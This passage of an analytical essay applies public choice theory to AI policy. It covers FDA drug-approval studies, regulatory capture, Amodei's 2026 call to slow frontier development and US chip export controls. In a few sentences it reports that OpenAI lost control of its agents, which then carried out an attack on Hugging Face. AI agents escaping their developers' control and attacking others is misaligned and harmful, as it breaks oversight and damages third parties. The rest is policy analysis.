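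The best-known attempt to measure the harm caused by officials' caution comes from drug regulation. Until 1962, US law gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) up to 180 days to block a new drug if the manufacturer had not adequately shown that it was safe. That year Congress also required proof that each drug worked, removed the time limit, and gave the agency control over clinical tests.

Congress changed the drug law after thalidomide, a sedative, caused birth defects in Europe. The main new requirement concerned drugs' effectiveness. But *Deadly Overcaution*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank, points out that thalidomide's danger was a matter of safety, and that the FDA had already kept the drug off the American market under the old law.

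Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, began by estimating how many new drugs would have appeared without the change. He modeled the number of new chemical compounds companies introduced each year, using the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of compounds already available. He fitted the model to data from 1948 to 1962 and projected it forward. It predicted about 41 new compounds a year after 1962, but companies introduced about 16.

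Next he asked whether the missing drugs had been worth having. If companies had been misleading doctors and patients before 1962, demand for a new drug should have fallen as people learned how well it worked. After 1962, when the FDA screened the claims, demand should have fallen less. He found almost no difference between the two periods. New compounds from 1960–62 held 8.3 percent of prescriptions in their categories one year after launch and the same share after four years.

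Peltzman valued the lost innovation at $300 million to $400 million a year. Weaker competition from new drugs also raised prices, at a cost of about $50 million. The savings on ineffective drugs were trivial when judged by buyers' behavior. When he instead used medical experts' opinions and pessimistic assumptions, he estimated savings of $100 million to $150 million, then cut that by more than half because demand for ineffective drugs fell over time anyway. Overall, the law cost consumers as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on their drug purchases. He concluded that an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have produced much the same results.

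Critics have questioned how much of the decline the law caused. A Cato Institute article on drug approval reports that the number of new drugs was already falling before the amendments took effect, and that other countries saw a similar decline. Peltzman's own figures show a drop from 63 new compounds in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. He replied that his model accounts for this drop, but he had only fifteen years of data to fit it to. His comparison with Britain provides some further evidence. American companies introduced 1.13 times as many new compounds as Britain in 1960–61, and 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. That is a fall of 54 percent relative to Britain, whereas the American figure for the same years was 66 percent below what his model predicted. So the law probably reduced innovation considerably, though perhaps by less than he thought.

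Peltzman's estimate of the benefits is less secure. He assumes that doctors and patients can tell from experience whether a drug works, which is difficult when many patients would have recovered anyway. The American Medical Association's evaluations give some support to the law. Peltzman classed 8 of the 80 compounds they covered from 1960–62 as ineffective or unproven, but only 2 of the 94 from 1964–70. The association also strongly criticized drugs that combined several older ingredients, a large category that he mostly left out of his estimates. He dealt with safety in a separate study, so the 1973 figures are not direct evidence about the kind of harm people most fear from AI.

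*Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2022) nonetheless supports the general finding with two later cases in which the government made approval easier. After changes to the rules for generic drugs in 2017, more manufacturers entered the market and prices fell. Faster approval of vaccines in 2020 had what Mulligan calls unprecedented net benefits. The vaccine decision also fits the blame formula, since during a pandemic everybody could see the harm from waiting.

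Olson's theory explains the 1962 law poorly. Olson usually describes a small industry gaining what the public loses, but Peltzman found no such gain for drug companies and ended by calling the law's popularity a paradox. The asymmetry of blame may partly explain that popularity, because it doesn't require an industry that profits from the rule. But Peltzman measured the law's effects, not officials' motives, so his results are only indirect evidence for that explanation.

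### Does competition discipline politicians?

The economist Donald Wittman made the most sweeping reply to public choice, in a 1989 article and then in *The Myth of Democratic Failure* (1995). He argued that economists praise competition in markets and then ignore it in politics. In his view, a wasteful policy gives a rival politician something to campaign against, and voters don't need to study every bill because they can follow the endorsements of people they trust and discount the claims of groups with an obvious stake. He also argued that political parties outlast any one politician, and that the wish to protect the party's reputation makes its members think further ahead.

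In the $10 rule example, a rival politician could offer the industry $1.5 billion in cash to give up the rule. The industry would be $500 million better off, and each citizen would pay $5 instead of $10. Wittman's argument implies that competition should push politicians toward such bargains. A defender of Olson would answer that the industry prefers the rule because voters would notice the cash. The dispute therefore depends largely on how well voters can see what a policy costs them.

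Voters can judge some AI policies fairly quickly, such as a rule that takes a popular product away. Political competition also reversed one large chip-control policy, when a new administration withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule. Wittman's mechanism is least convincing for rare catastrophes. A party can neglect a small annual risk for decades without losing an election over it. Voters' mistakes cancel out in a large electorate only when they are independent, and after a disaster most voters may err in the same direction.

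### Managers have bosses too

Buchanan's school of public choice holds that the same model of behavior should apply in markets and in politics. *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis* calls this the "argument for symmetry" and places the burden of proof on anyone who assumes that people behave differently in the two settings. Company managers also worry about the next few quarters, and a manager may lose her job for approving a disastrous product but keeps it if she delays a good one.

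Overcaution can arise without a government regulator. Peltzman found an example in hospitals, which often chose drugs by committee. One year after launch, compounds introduced in 1960–62 had 14 percent of sales in their categories outside hospitals but less than 6 percent inside them. After four years, hospitals had almost caught up. Peltzman suggested that large institutions might fear the publicity from a wrong decision that affects many patients, or that committees might simply be slow.

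However, officials and company managers often face a different balance of rewards. A drug reviewer gets no share of the revenue from a successful drug, while the managers who launch it may get bonuses and promotions. In the formula, *g* is larger for the managers, so they will accept more risk. For products that mainly harm their buyers, this may bring managers closer to society's rule, since buyers can go elsewhere. It may not do so for products that could cause catastrophic harm to outsiders, because the company's own losses are limited.

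### Predicting overregulation and neglect

A theory that explains both too much regulation and too little can seem to explain any outcome. Fear of blame would explain why officials ban a useful model, and concern about the next election would explain why they ignore a dangerous one. To be useful for policy, the theory has to specify in advance the conditions that lead to each error. The arguments above allow a rough attempt at this.

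| Condition | Expected error |
|---|---|
| An official must approve each release, and the public would trace a disaster to that approval | Too much caution |
| Nobody has to approve anything, and the danger is rare or distant | Neglect |
| An organized group gains from a rule whose cost is spread thinly over the public | Too many rules of that kind |
| The possible harm far exceeds any blame the official could suffer | Too little caution, even where approval is compulsory |

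For years, the U.S. government did little about catastrophic risk, and no federal official had to approve a frontier model. That fits the second row, but honest disagreement about the size of the risk would explain it equally well. Under de facto licensing, particular officials now make decisions that the public could blame them for. If the first row is right, reviews should become slower and stricter than the evidence of danger justifies, unless companies and customers complain loudly about delay. If officials routinely approve models after a quick look, that would be important evidence against the blame theory.

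Frontier AI also meets the condition in the last row, which suggests the opposite. The theory therefore makes a fairly clear prediction for models with moderate risks and a much less certain one for models that might cause a catastrophe. A skeptic of government can't assume that officials will always be too cautious with the second kind.

### What depends on institutions

Parts of the theory should hold under any government. No authority can know in advance every use people will find for a new technology. Large groups whose members each have little at stake will be harder to organize than small groups whose members each have a lot at stake. Officials everywhere have their own aims and bear only a fraction of the harm or benefit they cause.

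The rules strongly affect how badly these facts distort policy. Appointed officials with long terms, for example, don't face voters every two years. Econlib quotes Tullock's list of possible reforms, which includes proportional representation, larger majorities for some decisions, competition between government departments and contracting out. Most of these would change how the state makes decisions without making it smaller.

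The Cato Institute warns in its paper on state laws that governments often lack technical talent. Ball agrees that rigid pay scales and slow hiring can keep experts away, but he reports that the British and American AI safety institutes, which test frontier models, had by most accounts recruited able people. He worries more about money and equipment. Congress has underfunded the agency that enforces chip export controls and left it with outdated computer systems, even though both parties support its work.

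The FDA's later history gives the clearest evidence that institutions can change which way officials err. In the 1990s Congress set deadlines for drug reviews and made the agency more dependent on fees from drug companies. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) describes a study of the deadlines' effect by Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues. They used approval times for new drugs that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004, and found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later.

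The FDA found mistakes in the data, and Carpenter published corrections. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, the 88 drugs approved near deadlines between 1993 and 2005 had a 15 percent chance of a severe safety flag under the new figures, and Carpenter stood by his conclusion. If he is right, Congress had given reviewers a reason to hurry, and some of them made the opposite mistake from the one Peltzman described. A deadline can offset an official's fear of blame without providing better information about which products are dangerous.

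## Whether AI rules mainly protect the largest companies

Officials make mistakes when they fear blame or rush to meet a deadline, but many critics of AI regulation argue that bad rules also exist because some of the regulated companies wanted them. Economists call this regulatory capture, in which an industry, or part of it, comes to steer regulation for its own benefit.

### Regulation as something an industry acquires

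The economist George Stigler gave the best-known version of the idea in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He treated the state's power to coerce as a resource that industries try to use. An industry may want subsidies, limits on new competitors, action against substitutes (butter producers wanted to suppress margarine) or fixed prices. His central claim was that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. He allowed for exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey.

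Stigler argued that a powerful industry would want regulation rather than cash because cash attracts new firms, which would claim a share, whereas regulation can keep the benefit for existing firms. His example was American quotas on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year, although $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the industry just as much. He concluded that any industry with enough political power will try to control the entry of new firms.

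He tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railroads were losing short-distance freight to them. He expected looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where railroads mostly carried freight over long distances and so had less to fear, and where the roads were good. The data fitted his predictions, and the three factors together explained about half the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks. But a highway department acting in the public interest would also consider the quality of the roads, so the result does not rule out that motive.

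Stigler also did not think that the largest companies always win. Politicians give small firms more weight than a market would, because small firms are numerous and have votes. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 percent of the oil they used, and the largest only 3.8 percent. Start-ups and their investors may therefore also obtain favorable AI rules, including exemptions.

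Later scholars have narrowed the theory. A retrospective in ProMarket lists Stigler's famous sentence as the leading example of his overclaiming. Peltzman, whose drug approval study appears above, defends a milder form of Stigler's broader insights (summarized in Conversable Economist, 2022). A rule can do good on balance and still weaken competition. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, for example, aimed to make American banks safer, but its costs led many smaller banks to close or sell.

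### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains how a rule that enriches an industry such as oil refining can pass even though politicians can't easily tell voters that this is its purpose. Baptists argued publicly for laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, supported the same laws because they quietly made money while their legal competitors were closed.

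Bootleggers and Baptists want different details in a rule, and those details can reveal their alliance. Bootleggers want to limit legal sales but not drinking. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) lists warning signs such as stricter standards for new plants than for old ones, and rules that prescribe a particular technology. A 1977 law required every new coal-fired power plant to install expensive scrubbers to clean its smoke, even if it burned clean coal. Environmentalists celebrated, and so did producers of dirty coal, because new plants could no longer avoid scrubbers by burning clean coal.

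Yandle's other example concerns the northern spotted owl. Rules to protect it restricted logging on 320,000 acres belonging to the timber company Weyerhaeuser, but closed more than five million acres of federal forest to loggers. Lumber prices soared, and the company's quarterly profit rose 81 percent from a year earlier. The owl may still have needed protecting. The theory explains how a rule gets political support, but whether the rule does more good than harm is a separate question.

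### Fixed costs and costs that grow with size

Suppose that safety tests, audits and reports cost every AI developer $5 million a year. A start-up with $20 million in revenue would spend 25 percent of it on compliance, while a company with $20 billion would spend 0.025 percent. If the large company keeps 30 cents of each extra dollar of sales as profit, it would recover its compliance costs once the rule protected about $17 million of its sales from competitors, which is less than 0.1 percent of its revenue.

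Facebook's founder Mark Zuckerberg said in 2018 that a company as large as his had the resources to comply with more rules, but that a small one might struggle, according to the libertarian magazine Reason.

If the rule exempts developers with $500 million or less in revenue, the start-up pays nothing and the smallest company covered pays 1 percent of its revenue. Some rules would also cost large companies more than audits do. If a compulsory delay before each release cost the large developer 2 percent of its annual revenue, it would lose $400 million, eighty times the cost of the audits. The developer would have a commercial reason to want that delay only if the rule also held back its rivals or saved it a great deal of spending.

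### The September call to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could catch up. He had seen little sense in similar proposals in 2023. According to *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026), he thought the models of that time were too weak to act coherently on their own or do serious harm. He changed his mind because AI was speeding up the creation of its own successors and OpenAI had lost control of its agents in the Hugging Face attack.

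His plan, which Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* and The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describe, has three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators permanent access to its systems, much like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with a waiver from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.
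3. The United States and its allies seek agreements with China, starting with a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons and possibly ending with a full pause.

Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised evaluators the same access. Elon Musk of xAI wrote that Amodei was right. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the direction but thought the details needed work, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*.

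David Sacks, a venture capitalist who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, replied "go ahead" on September 13. In a post reprinted by Townhall (2026), he argued that Anthropic and OpenAI together set the pace of frontier AI and can slow down without anyone's permission. He accused them of wanting to suspend antitrust law so they could form a cartel, and to replace product liability with official approvals. He also thought slowing down was good business, because a cyberattack carried out with their models could expose them to enormous lawsuits and customers already preferred models that behave predictably. If they refused to slow down without their favorite regulations, he wrote, everyone would know they had wanted regulatory capture all along.

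Conservative publications developed the charge that AI rules mainly protect the largest companies. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* points out that slower development would let unprofitable companies cut spending without fear that a rival would overtake them. It also questions whether the evaluators are independent. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, a funder of the evaluation group METR. He now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. Anthropic has since hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years. An article in Townhall predicts that audits and federal approvals would overwhelm potential competitors with paperwork.

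Some on the left share this suspicion. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, and *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) calls for regulation that Anthropic and OpenAI haven't designed. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public. These writers conclude from the companies' self-interest that somebody else should write the rules, while Sacks and the conservative critics conclude that there should be fewer rules.

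Critics who accuse the companies of regulatory capture also disagree about how competitive the AI market is. Sacks describes a duopoly with a growing lead, while the Townhall article that reprints his post calls AI one of the most competitive sectors in America. If Sacks is right, the leaders can slow down without being overtaken, but rules for the frontier would barely affect most small companies. New rules could do more damage to challengers if the market is fiercely competitive, but a leader that slowed down alone would soon lose its place.

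### Whether a leader can slow down alone

If a developer is six months ahead and slows to half its rivals' speed, the rivals gain half a month on it every month and catch up after a year. This supports Sacks only until they catch up, when the most cautious company loses its lead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the resulting problem, in which each company might prefer that everyone slow down but doesn't want to go first.

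Companies can still take some steps on their own. Holland & Knight reports that OpenAI paused part of its training and its work on the next Astra model after the Hugging Face attack. In ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman says his company does not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to address safety. Amodei's first step needs no permission either, so Sacks is right about a good part of the plan.

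Amodei's second step faces a real antitrust problem. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that when competitors agree to limit output, courts usually condemn the agreement without considering its justification. Arguing that the agreement promotes safety might not protect the companies. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would endanger the public. A company that lost such a case could owe three times the damage it had caused.

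The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. If each decides for itself, there is no agreement to prosecute. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests models and triggers pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend. A formal pact is the riskiest, because the features that would make it work, such as firm commitments and penalties for cheating, are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement. Sacks told the companies to "agree" not to build superintelligence but mocked their request for a waiver, and he did not explain how they could safely agree without one.

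*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) had already described the companies' fear of antitrust investigations and quoted Anthropic's request for official guidance, so Anthropic did not invent this problem for its September campaign. But a real legal obstacle does not justify removing the law. Felstead opposes a general exemption and wants a narrow one that companies cannot use as cover for ordinary collusion. He thinks a statute requiring developers to stop at specified danger levels would be the cleanest solution, because companies obeying it would not be conspiring. The statute would also mean that companies no longer decide when to stop.

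### Supporters with nothing to sell

Many people who want AI rules would gain nothing from a cartel. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left the industry days before Amodei's essay appeared. In AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026), he accuses both companies of "gambling with our lives." Senator Sanders wants the government to own half of each leading company, which would not serve their shareholders.

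The employees who signed a July petition for government help with pacing are a less clear-cut case, since many presumably own shares in their companies. Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, told Fortune (2026) that the signers he had talked to wanted the option to slow down later and were not asking for a pause.

The presence of sincere supporters shows that AI safety is not merely a corporate invention, but it does not refute the charge of capture, because Yandle's theory predicts such supporters. Whether companies are using a sincere cause for their own purposes has to be judged by what they ask for and whether they get it.

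### What would count as evidence

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that scholars and journalists diagnose capture far too easily. (Carpenter is the political scientist who studied deadlines for drug approval.) They set three requirements for anyone who alleges it:

- Give an account of the public interest that other people could show to be wrong.
- Show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's.
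- Show that the industry intended this shift, acted to bring it about, and was effective enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

The fact that a company benefits from a rule does not prove capture, because almost any rule benefits someone. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the new federal railroad commission. He predicted that the commission would satisfy the public while doing little, and would come to see things as the railroads did. Scholars have quoted his letter ever since as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss answer that it proves only that one interested observer predicted capture. Zuckerberg's remark about large companies has the same limitation.

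They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a completely new system, from weak capture, where industry influence makes a rule worse but still worth having. Suppose a testing rule prevents $10 billion of harm and costs $4 billion. If lobbying wastes another $2 billion, the public still gains $4 billion and should try to fix the rule. If lobbying wastes $7 billion, the public loses $1 billion and should abolish or replace it. Small-government writers often go straight from evidence of influence to abolition, which makes sense only when capture is strong.

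For AI, four kinds of evidence help to separate capture from sincere concern.

| Evidence | Points toward capture | Points toward sincere concern |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Every developer, whatever its size | Mainly those whose models could do great harm |
| What a company lobbies for | Only rules that hurt its rivals more | Some rules that cost it more than its rivals |
| Who pays to defeat regulation | Small challengers | Other large companies and their investors |
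| Treatment of new entrants | Stricter rules than for existing companies | Exemptions, or the same rules at the same level of danger |

### Who is covered

California's SB 53, the main American statute, fits the sincere explanation fairly well. It applies to developers that train a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall only on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A start-up that builds an app on someone else's model is far below both thresholds. The law has no grandfather clause of the kind Yandle warned about.

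The American Conservative sees such thresholds differently. During the Great Depression, the president of General Electric proposed that companies form trade associations to keep prices up, and his plan covered only those with at least fifty employees. Exempting small firms therefore doesn't prove good intentions, but it weakens a cartel because firms outside it can undercut its members. The industries Stigler described wanted to control entry for this reason.

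A limit on the pace of progress is more worrying than a reporting duty, though its effect depends heavily on its wording. A rule that slowed only the most advanced models would let other companies catch up, while one that slowed every developer equally would keep the leader ahead for as long as the rule lasted. Amodei's September essay called for regulating all American frontier companies, including unwilling ones, so the rules would apply to a challenger as soon as it reached the frontier.

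### What the companies lobbied for

Large AI companies have lobbied for different policies. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and Amodei publicly opposed a proposal in Congress to block state AI laws for ten years. OpenAI asked the White House that March for relief from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. It later urged California's governor to treat companies that had accepted comparable European or federal commitments as complying with the state's rules. Both companies could easily afford to comply with SB 53, so based on the fixed-cost argument alone, one would have expected both to support it.

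Altman has also changed his position. In 2023 he suggested to the Senate that a new agency license the most capable models, and critics accused him of seeking protection from competitors. In 2025 he told senators that requiring approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership. In 2026 he supported slowing down, after his own company's models had attacked Hugging Face. These changes could reflect alarm or a fear of lawsuits.

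Anthropic's support for controls on chip exports is harder to interpret. The controls hold back Chinese developers whose cheap models compete with Anthropic's, so they help the company commercially as well as addressing its stated fears. Nvidia, which sells the chips, lobbied against the controls.

### Political spending and capture into inaction

Most of the political money in this debate comes from opponents of strict regulation. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise unlimited sums for election spending), said it raised $125 million in 2025. It favors a single national framework over state rules, and its early backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million, less than a sixth as much, to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

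Direct lobbying is similarly lopsided. In federal disclosures for 2025, Meta reported spending about $26 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic each reported about $3 million. Meta's total covers many subjects besides AI, so it overstates the difference in AI lobbying. Meta also set up its own super PACs to support candidates friendly to the AI industry.

These figures fit poorly with the idea that the industry as a whole wants regulation to keep out competitors. They fit better with what Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, call corrosive capture, in which companies press the government to weaken rules or not to make them. Moss and Carpenter think corrosive capture is probably now considerably more common than the use of regulation to block entry, although critics of government who draw on Stigler usually picture an industry obtaining rules rather than preventing them.

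Claims of corrosive capture must meet the same standard of proof, and the evidence for them is incomplete. Spending did not always bring success. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ten-year block on state laws from a budget bill, and California enacted SB 53 that September. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which was close to what the industry's donors wanted. But he had his own reasons, including competition with China, and many people with no stake in AI companies also dislike having fifty sets of rules.

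Sacks is a difficult case for the same reason as Amodei. He came to the White House from venture capital and helped shorten the government's early access to new models. He may sincerely believe this was best for the country. Anyone who treats Amodei's shares in Anthropic as proof of capture should be equally suspicious when technology investors advise the government to do less.

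## Export controls on AI chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the chips that companies use to train and run advanced AI models. The Biden and Trump administrations have tightened, loosened, withdrawn and rewritten the rules, while Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, has lobbied hard to keep its Chinese customers. This four-year record provides a test of what critics of government predict.

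### How a chip control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes the Commerce Department to list sensitive items and require a license to export them. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules. Federal agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before it takes effect, but the act exempts export controls from this requirement. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), for example, took effect the day it was published.

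BIS identifies AI chips mainly by their "total processing performance," or TPP:

TPP = 2 × *M* × *b*

Here *M* is the maximum number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can do per second, in trillions, and *b* is the bit length of the numbers it works with. The formula multiplies by two because each step is counted as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989.5 trillion steps per second with 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8, or 15,832. Analysts often measure a country's computing capacity in "H100-equivalents."

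Whether an exporter gets a license depends on who is buying the chip and where it is going. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may presume approval, presume denial or decide case by case. Under one rule, described in Ball's *Diffusion Confusion* in Hyperdimensional, four departments voted on large orders and a tie meant refusal, which made inaction the safe choice for a cautious official.

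Most advanced AI chips are made outside the United States, so American export controls also have to cover foreign companies. "Foreign direct product" rules do this by requiring an American license for foreign-made items produced with certain American technology, software or equipment. Almost every advanced chip factory relies on some of these. The rules give Washington great power over other countries' trade, but also give those countries a reason to build factories without American equipment.

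### Rules that breed rules

The first controls, in October 2022, covered chips that combined high performance with fast connections to other chips, since training a large model takes thousands of chips working together. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which matched the performance of its best products but had slower connections. Chinese companies bought them in large numbers, and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model on H800s.

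The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this gap a year later with its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, the rule replaced the connection-speed test with one based on performance density, which relates a chip's computing power to its size. Companies also had to notify BIS before selling certain chips just below the threshold. To stop buyers from routing orders through other places, BIS extended license requirements to 43 countries. Nvidia then developed the H20, another chip for China that complied with the new limits.

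The Bureau of Industry and Security made further repairs to the controls with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which extended American jurisdiction over foreign-made goods. In January 2025 the bureau added checks for the factories that make and package chips.

Ball summarizes this history as "rules beget rules." He counted most of a thousand pages in three years, without a vote by any member of Congress. His description is accurate, and more rules followed over the next two years, as he predicted. But it is less clear what this proves. Any rule that people have good reason to evade will need amendments, and tax law is full of them. The added complexity is a drawback to weigh against whatever the rule achieves. A broad ban on powerful chips would have needed fewer pages but cost sellers more.

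Companies also contributed to the complexity of the controls, because the exceptions and clear instructions they want make the rules longer. Ball notes that many companies lobbied for adjustments, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) presents its new procedures as a response to public requests.

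### The AI Diffusion Rule

By the end of 2024, Chinese companies could still order chips through countries such as Singapore or rent computing power from data centers in Southeast Asia. In its last week, the Biden administration announced a much larger repair. The AI Diffusion Rule required a license for advanced chips going to any country, then made exceptions according to three tiers:

- The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips with few restrictions.
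- About 150 other countries, among them Israel and several NATO members, faced limits on how much they could buy.
- China, Russia, Iran and others under an American arms embargo remained almost completely shut out.

A buyer in the middle tier could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license. Larger orders needed a license and counted toward a national cap of 50,000 H100-equivalents. A company that met strict security standards could apply for a separate allowance of up to 320,000 by the end of 2027. Cloud companies from the top tier could get approval to build data centers around the world, but they had to keep at least 75 percent of their computing power in top-tier countries and could put no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country.

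The rule also covered model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) explains that the rule controlled the weights of closed models trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more operations, including some trained abroad on controlled chips. Published weights were exempt. If someone published a model above the threshold, the threshold would rise to match, since there is little point in restricting closed weights when rivals can download an equivalent model.

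Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) calls the result "a centrally planned global computing economy." Approved cloud companies could use most of their 25 percent foreign allowance by serving three large countries at 7 percent each, leaving little for other countries. These companies would also grow close to their regulators and press for rules that keep newcomers out. Countries that could not get enough American chips would turn to other suppliers, including Chinese ones. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warns of a slow drift toward other suppliers, and says the exemption for published weights would push middle-tier countries toward open models. In a comment to BIS, a Cato Institute analyst argued that American developers need users around the world because usage data helps improve their models.

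Hayek's argument applies better to this rule than to most AI policy. Officials had to decide years ahead how much computing power each of about 150 countries should have, when nobody knew what people there would use it for. Ball adds that the rule assumed AI would keep depending on large clusters of scarce high-end chips, so regulators would see an invention that changed this as a threat.

The evidence for capture is weaker. Oracle, a large American cloud company, was a natural candidate for the privileged status, yet its executive vice president called the plan "wildly overbroad" in Glueck (2025), *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*. Companies might have learned to profit from the rule later, but the government dropped it first. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports that BIS told its officers not to enforce the rule. Companies would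 have had to comply with most of it from May 15, 2025. BIS announced no replacement. The warnings about central planning and foreign drift therefore remain predictions about a policy the government never put into practice.

Ball was more ambivalent about the rule than his slogan suggests. He thought it would mostly lock in the dominance American companies had already won, and might even simplify large foreign purchases, which until then had needed separate deals. The administration dropped the controls on model weights along with the rest. In June 2026, however, it used export-control powers against finished models, as Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* recounts.

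### Licenses for a share of the revenue

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China by requiring a license. By then China had imported almost $18 billion worth of them. In July the administration reversed the decision, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from such chips in China in return for licenses. China then restricted imports of the H20.

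The administration went further in December 2025 and agreed to let Nvidia sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a much stronger chip, with 25 percent going to the government. The following month BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed. Among other conditions, an exporter has to certify that:

- the sales will not delay any order from an American customer;
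- its shipments of the chip to China will not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States;
- the Chinese buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely;
- an independent American laboratory will test the chips in the United States before export.

The last condition means chips made in Taiwan must first enter the United States, where the government can collect its 25 percent as an import tariff.

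Small-government critics have good reason to dislike these arrangements. Congress allowed BIS to restrict trade for reasons of security and foreign policy. A payment to the Treasury does not make a dangerous chip safer in Chinese hands, and the government has no security reason to hold up the sale of a harmless one. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 act forbids fees for license applications. A revenue share also gives officials a reason to approve sales, when before they risked only blame for doing so. With a 15 percent share, the government would lose $2.7 billion by refusing $18 billion in sales. The controls can also become leverage in trade talks, and then buyers and allies cannot tell which restrictions Washington would keep on their merits.

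### Nvidia's lobbying

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the H200 decision followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had built a close relationship with Trump. Huang told senators that he gave $25 million toward Trump's White House ballroom and attended a $1 million dinner at Mar-a-Lago (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

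In 2025 Nvidia also led a campaign, with White House support, to remove the Gain AI Act from the annual defense bill. The act would have given American companies priority over buyers in China for AI chips. Its sponsor, the Republican senator Jim Banks, says that Nvidia spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists against it. Nvidia has also changed its position on tracking chips after export. Eastland writes in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia and others in an industry group had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Days before Huang's hearing, Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud customers to install its tracking software.

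This record fits what Moss and Carpenter call corrosive capture. It also fits Olson's account of small groups, because Nvidia stands to gain billions from looser controls while the possible harm is spread across everyone. But the record does not prove that Huang's access to Trump caused the favorable decision. An official could approve foreign sales in good faith, based on the argument in Brookings that they pay for the next generation of American chips.

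The revenue deals and Nvidia's lobbying both led to looser controls. A theory that restrictions grow steadily because officials fear blame and seek power would not have predicted this. Public choice theory can explain the loosening by the gains to Nvidia and the Treasury. But that explanation doesn't support a general rule that officials control too much, and someone who thinks the chips are dangerous can cite the same incentives to argue that officials control too little.

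### Renting chips instead of buying them

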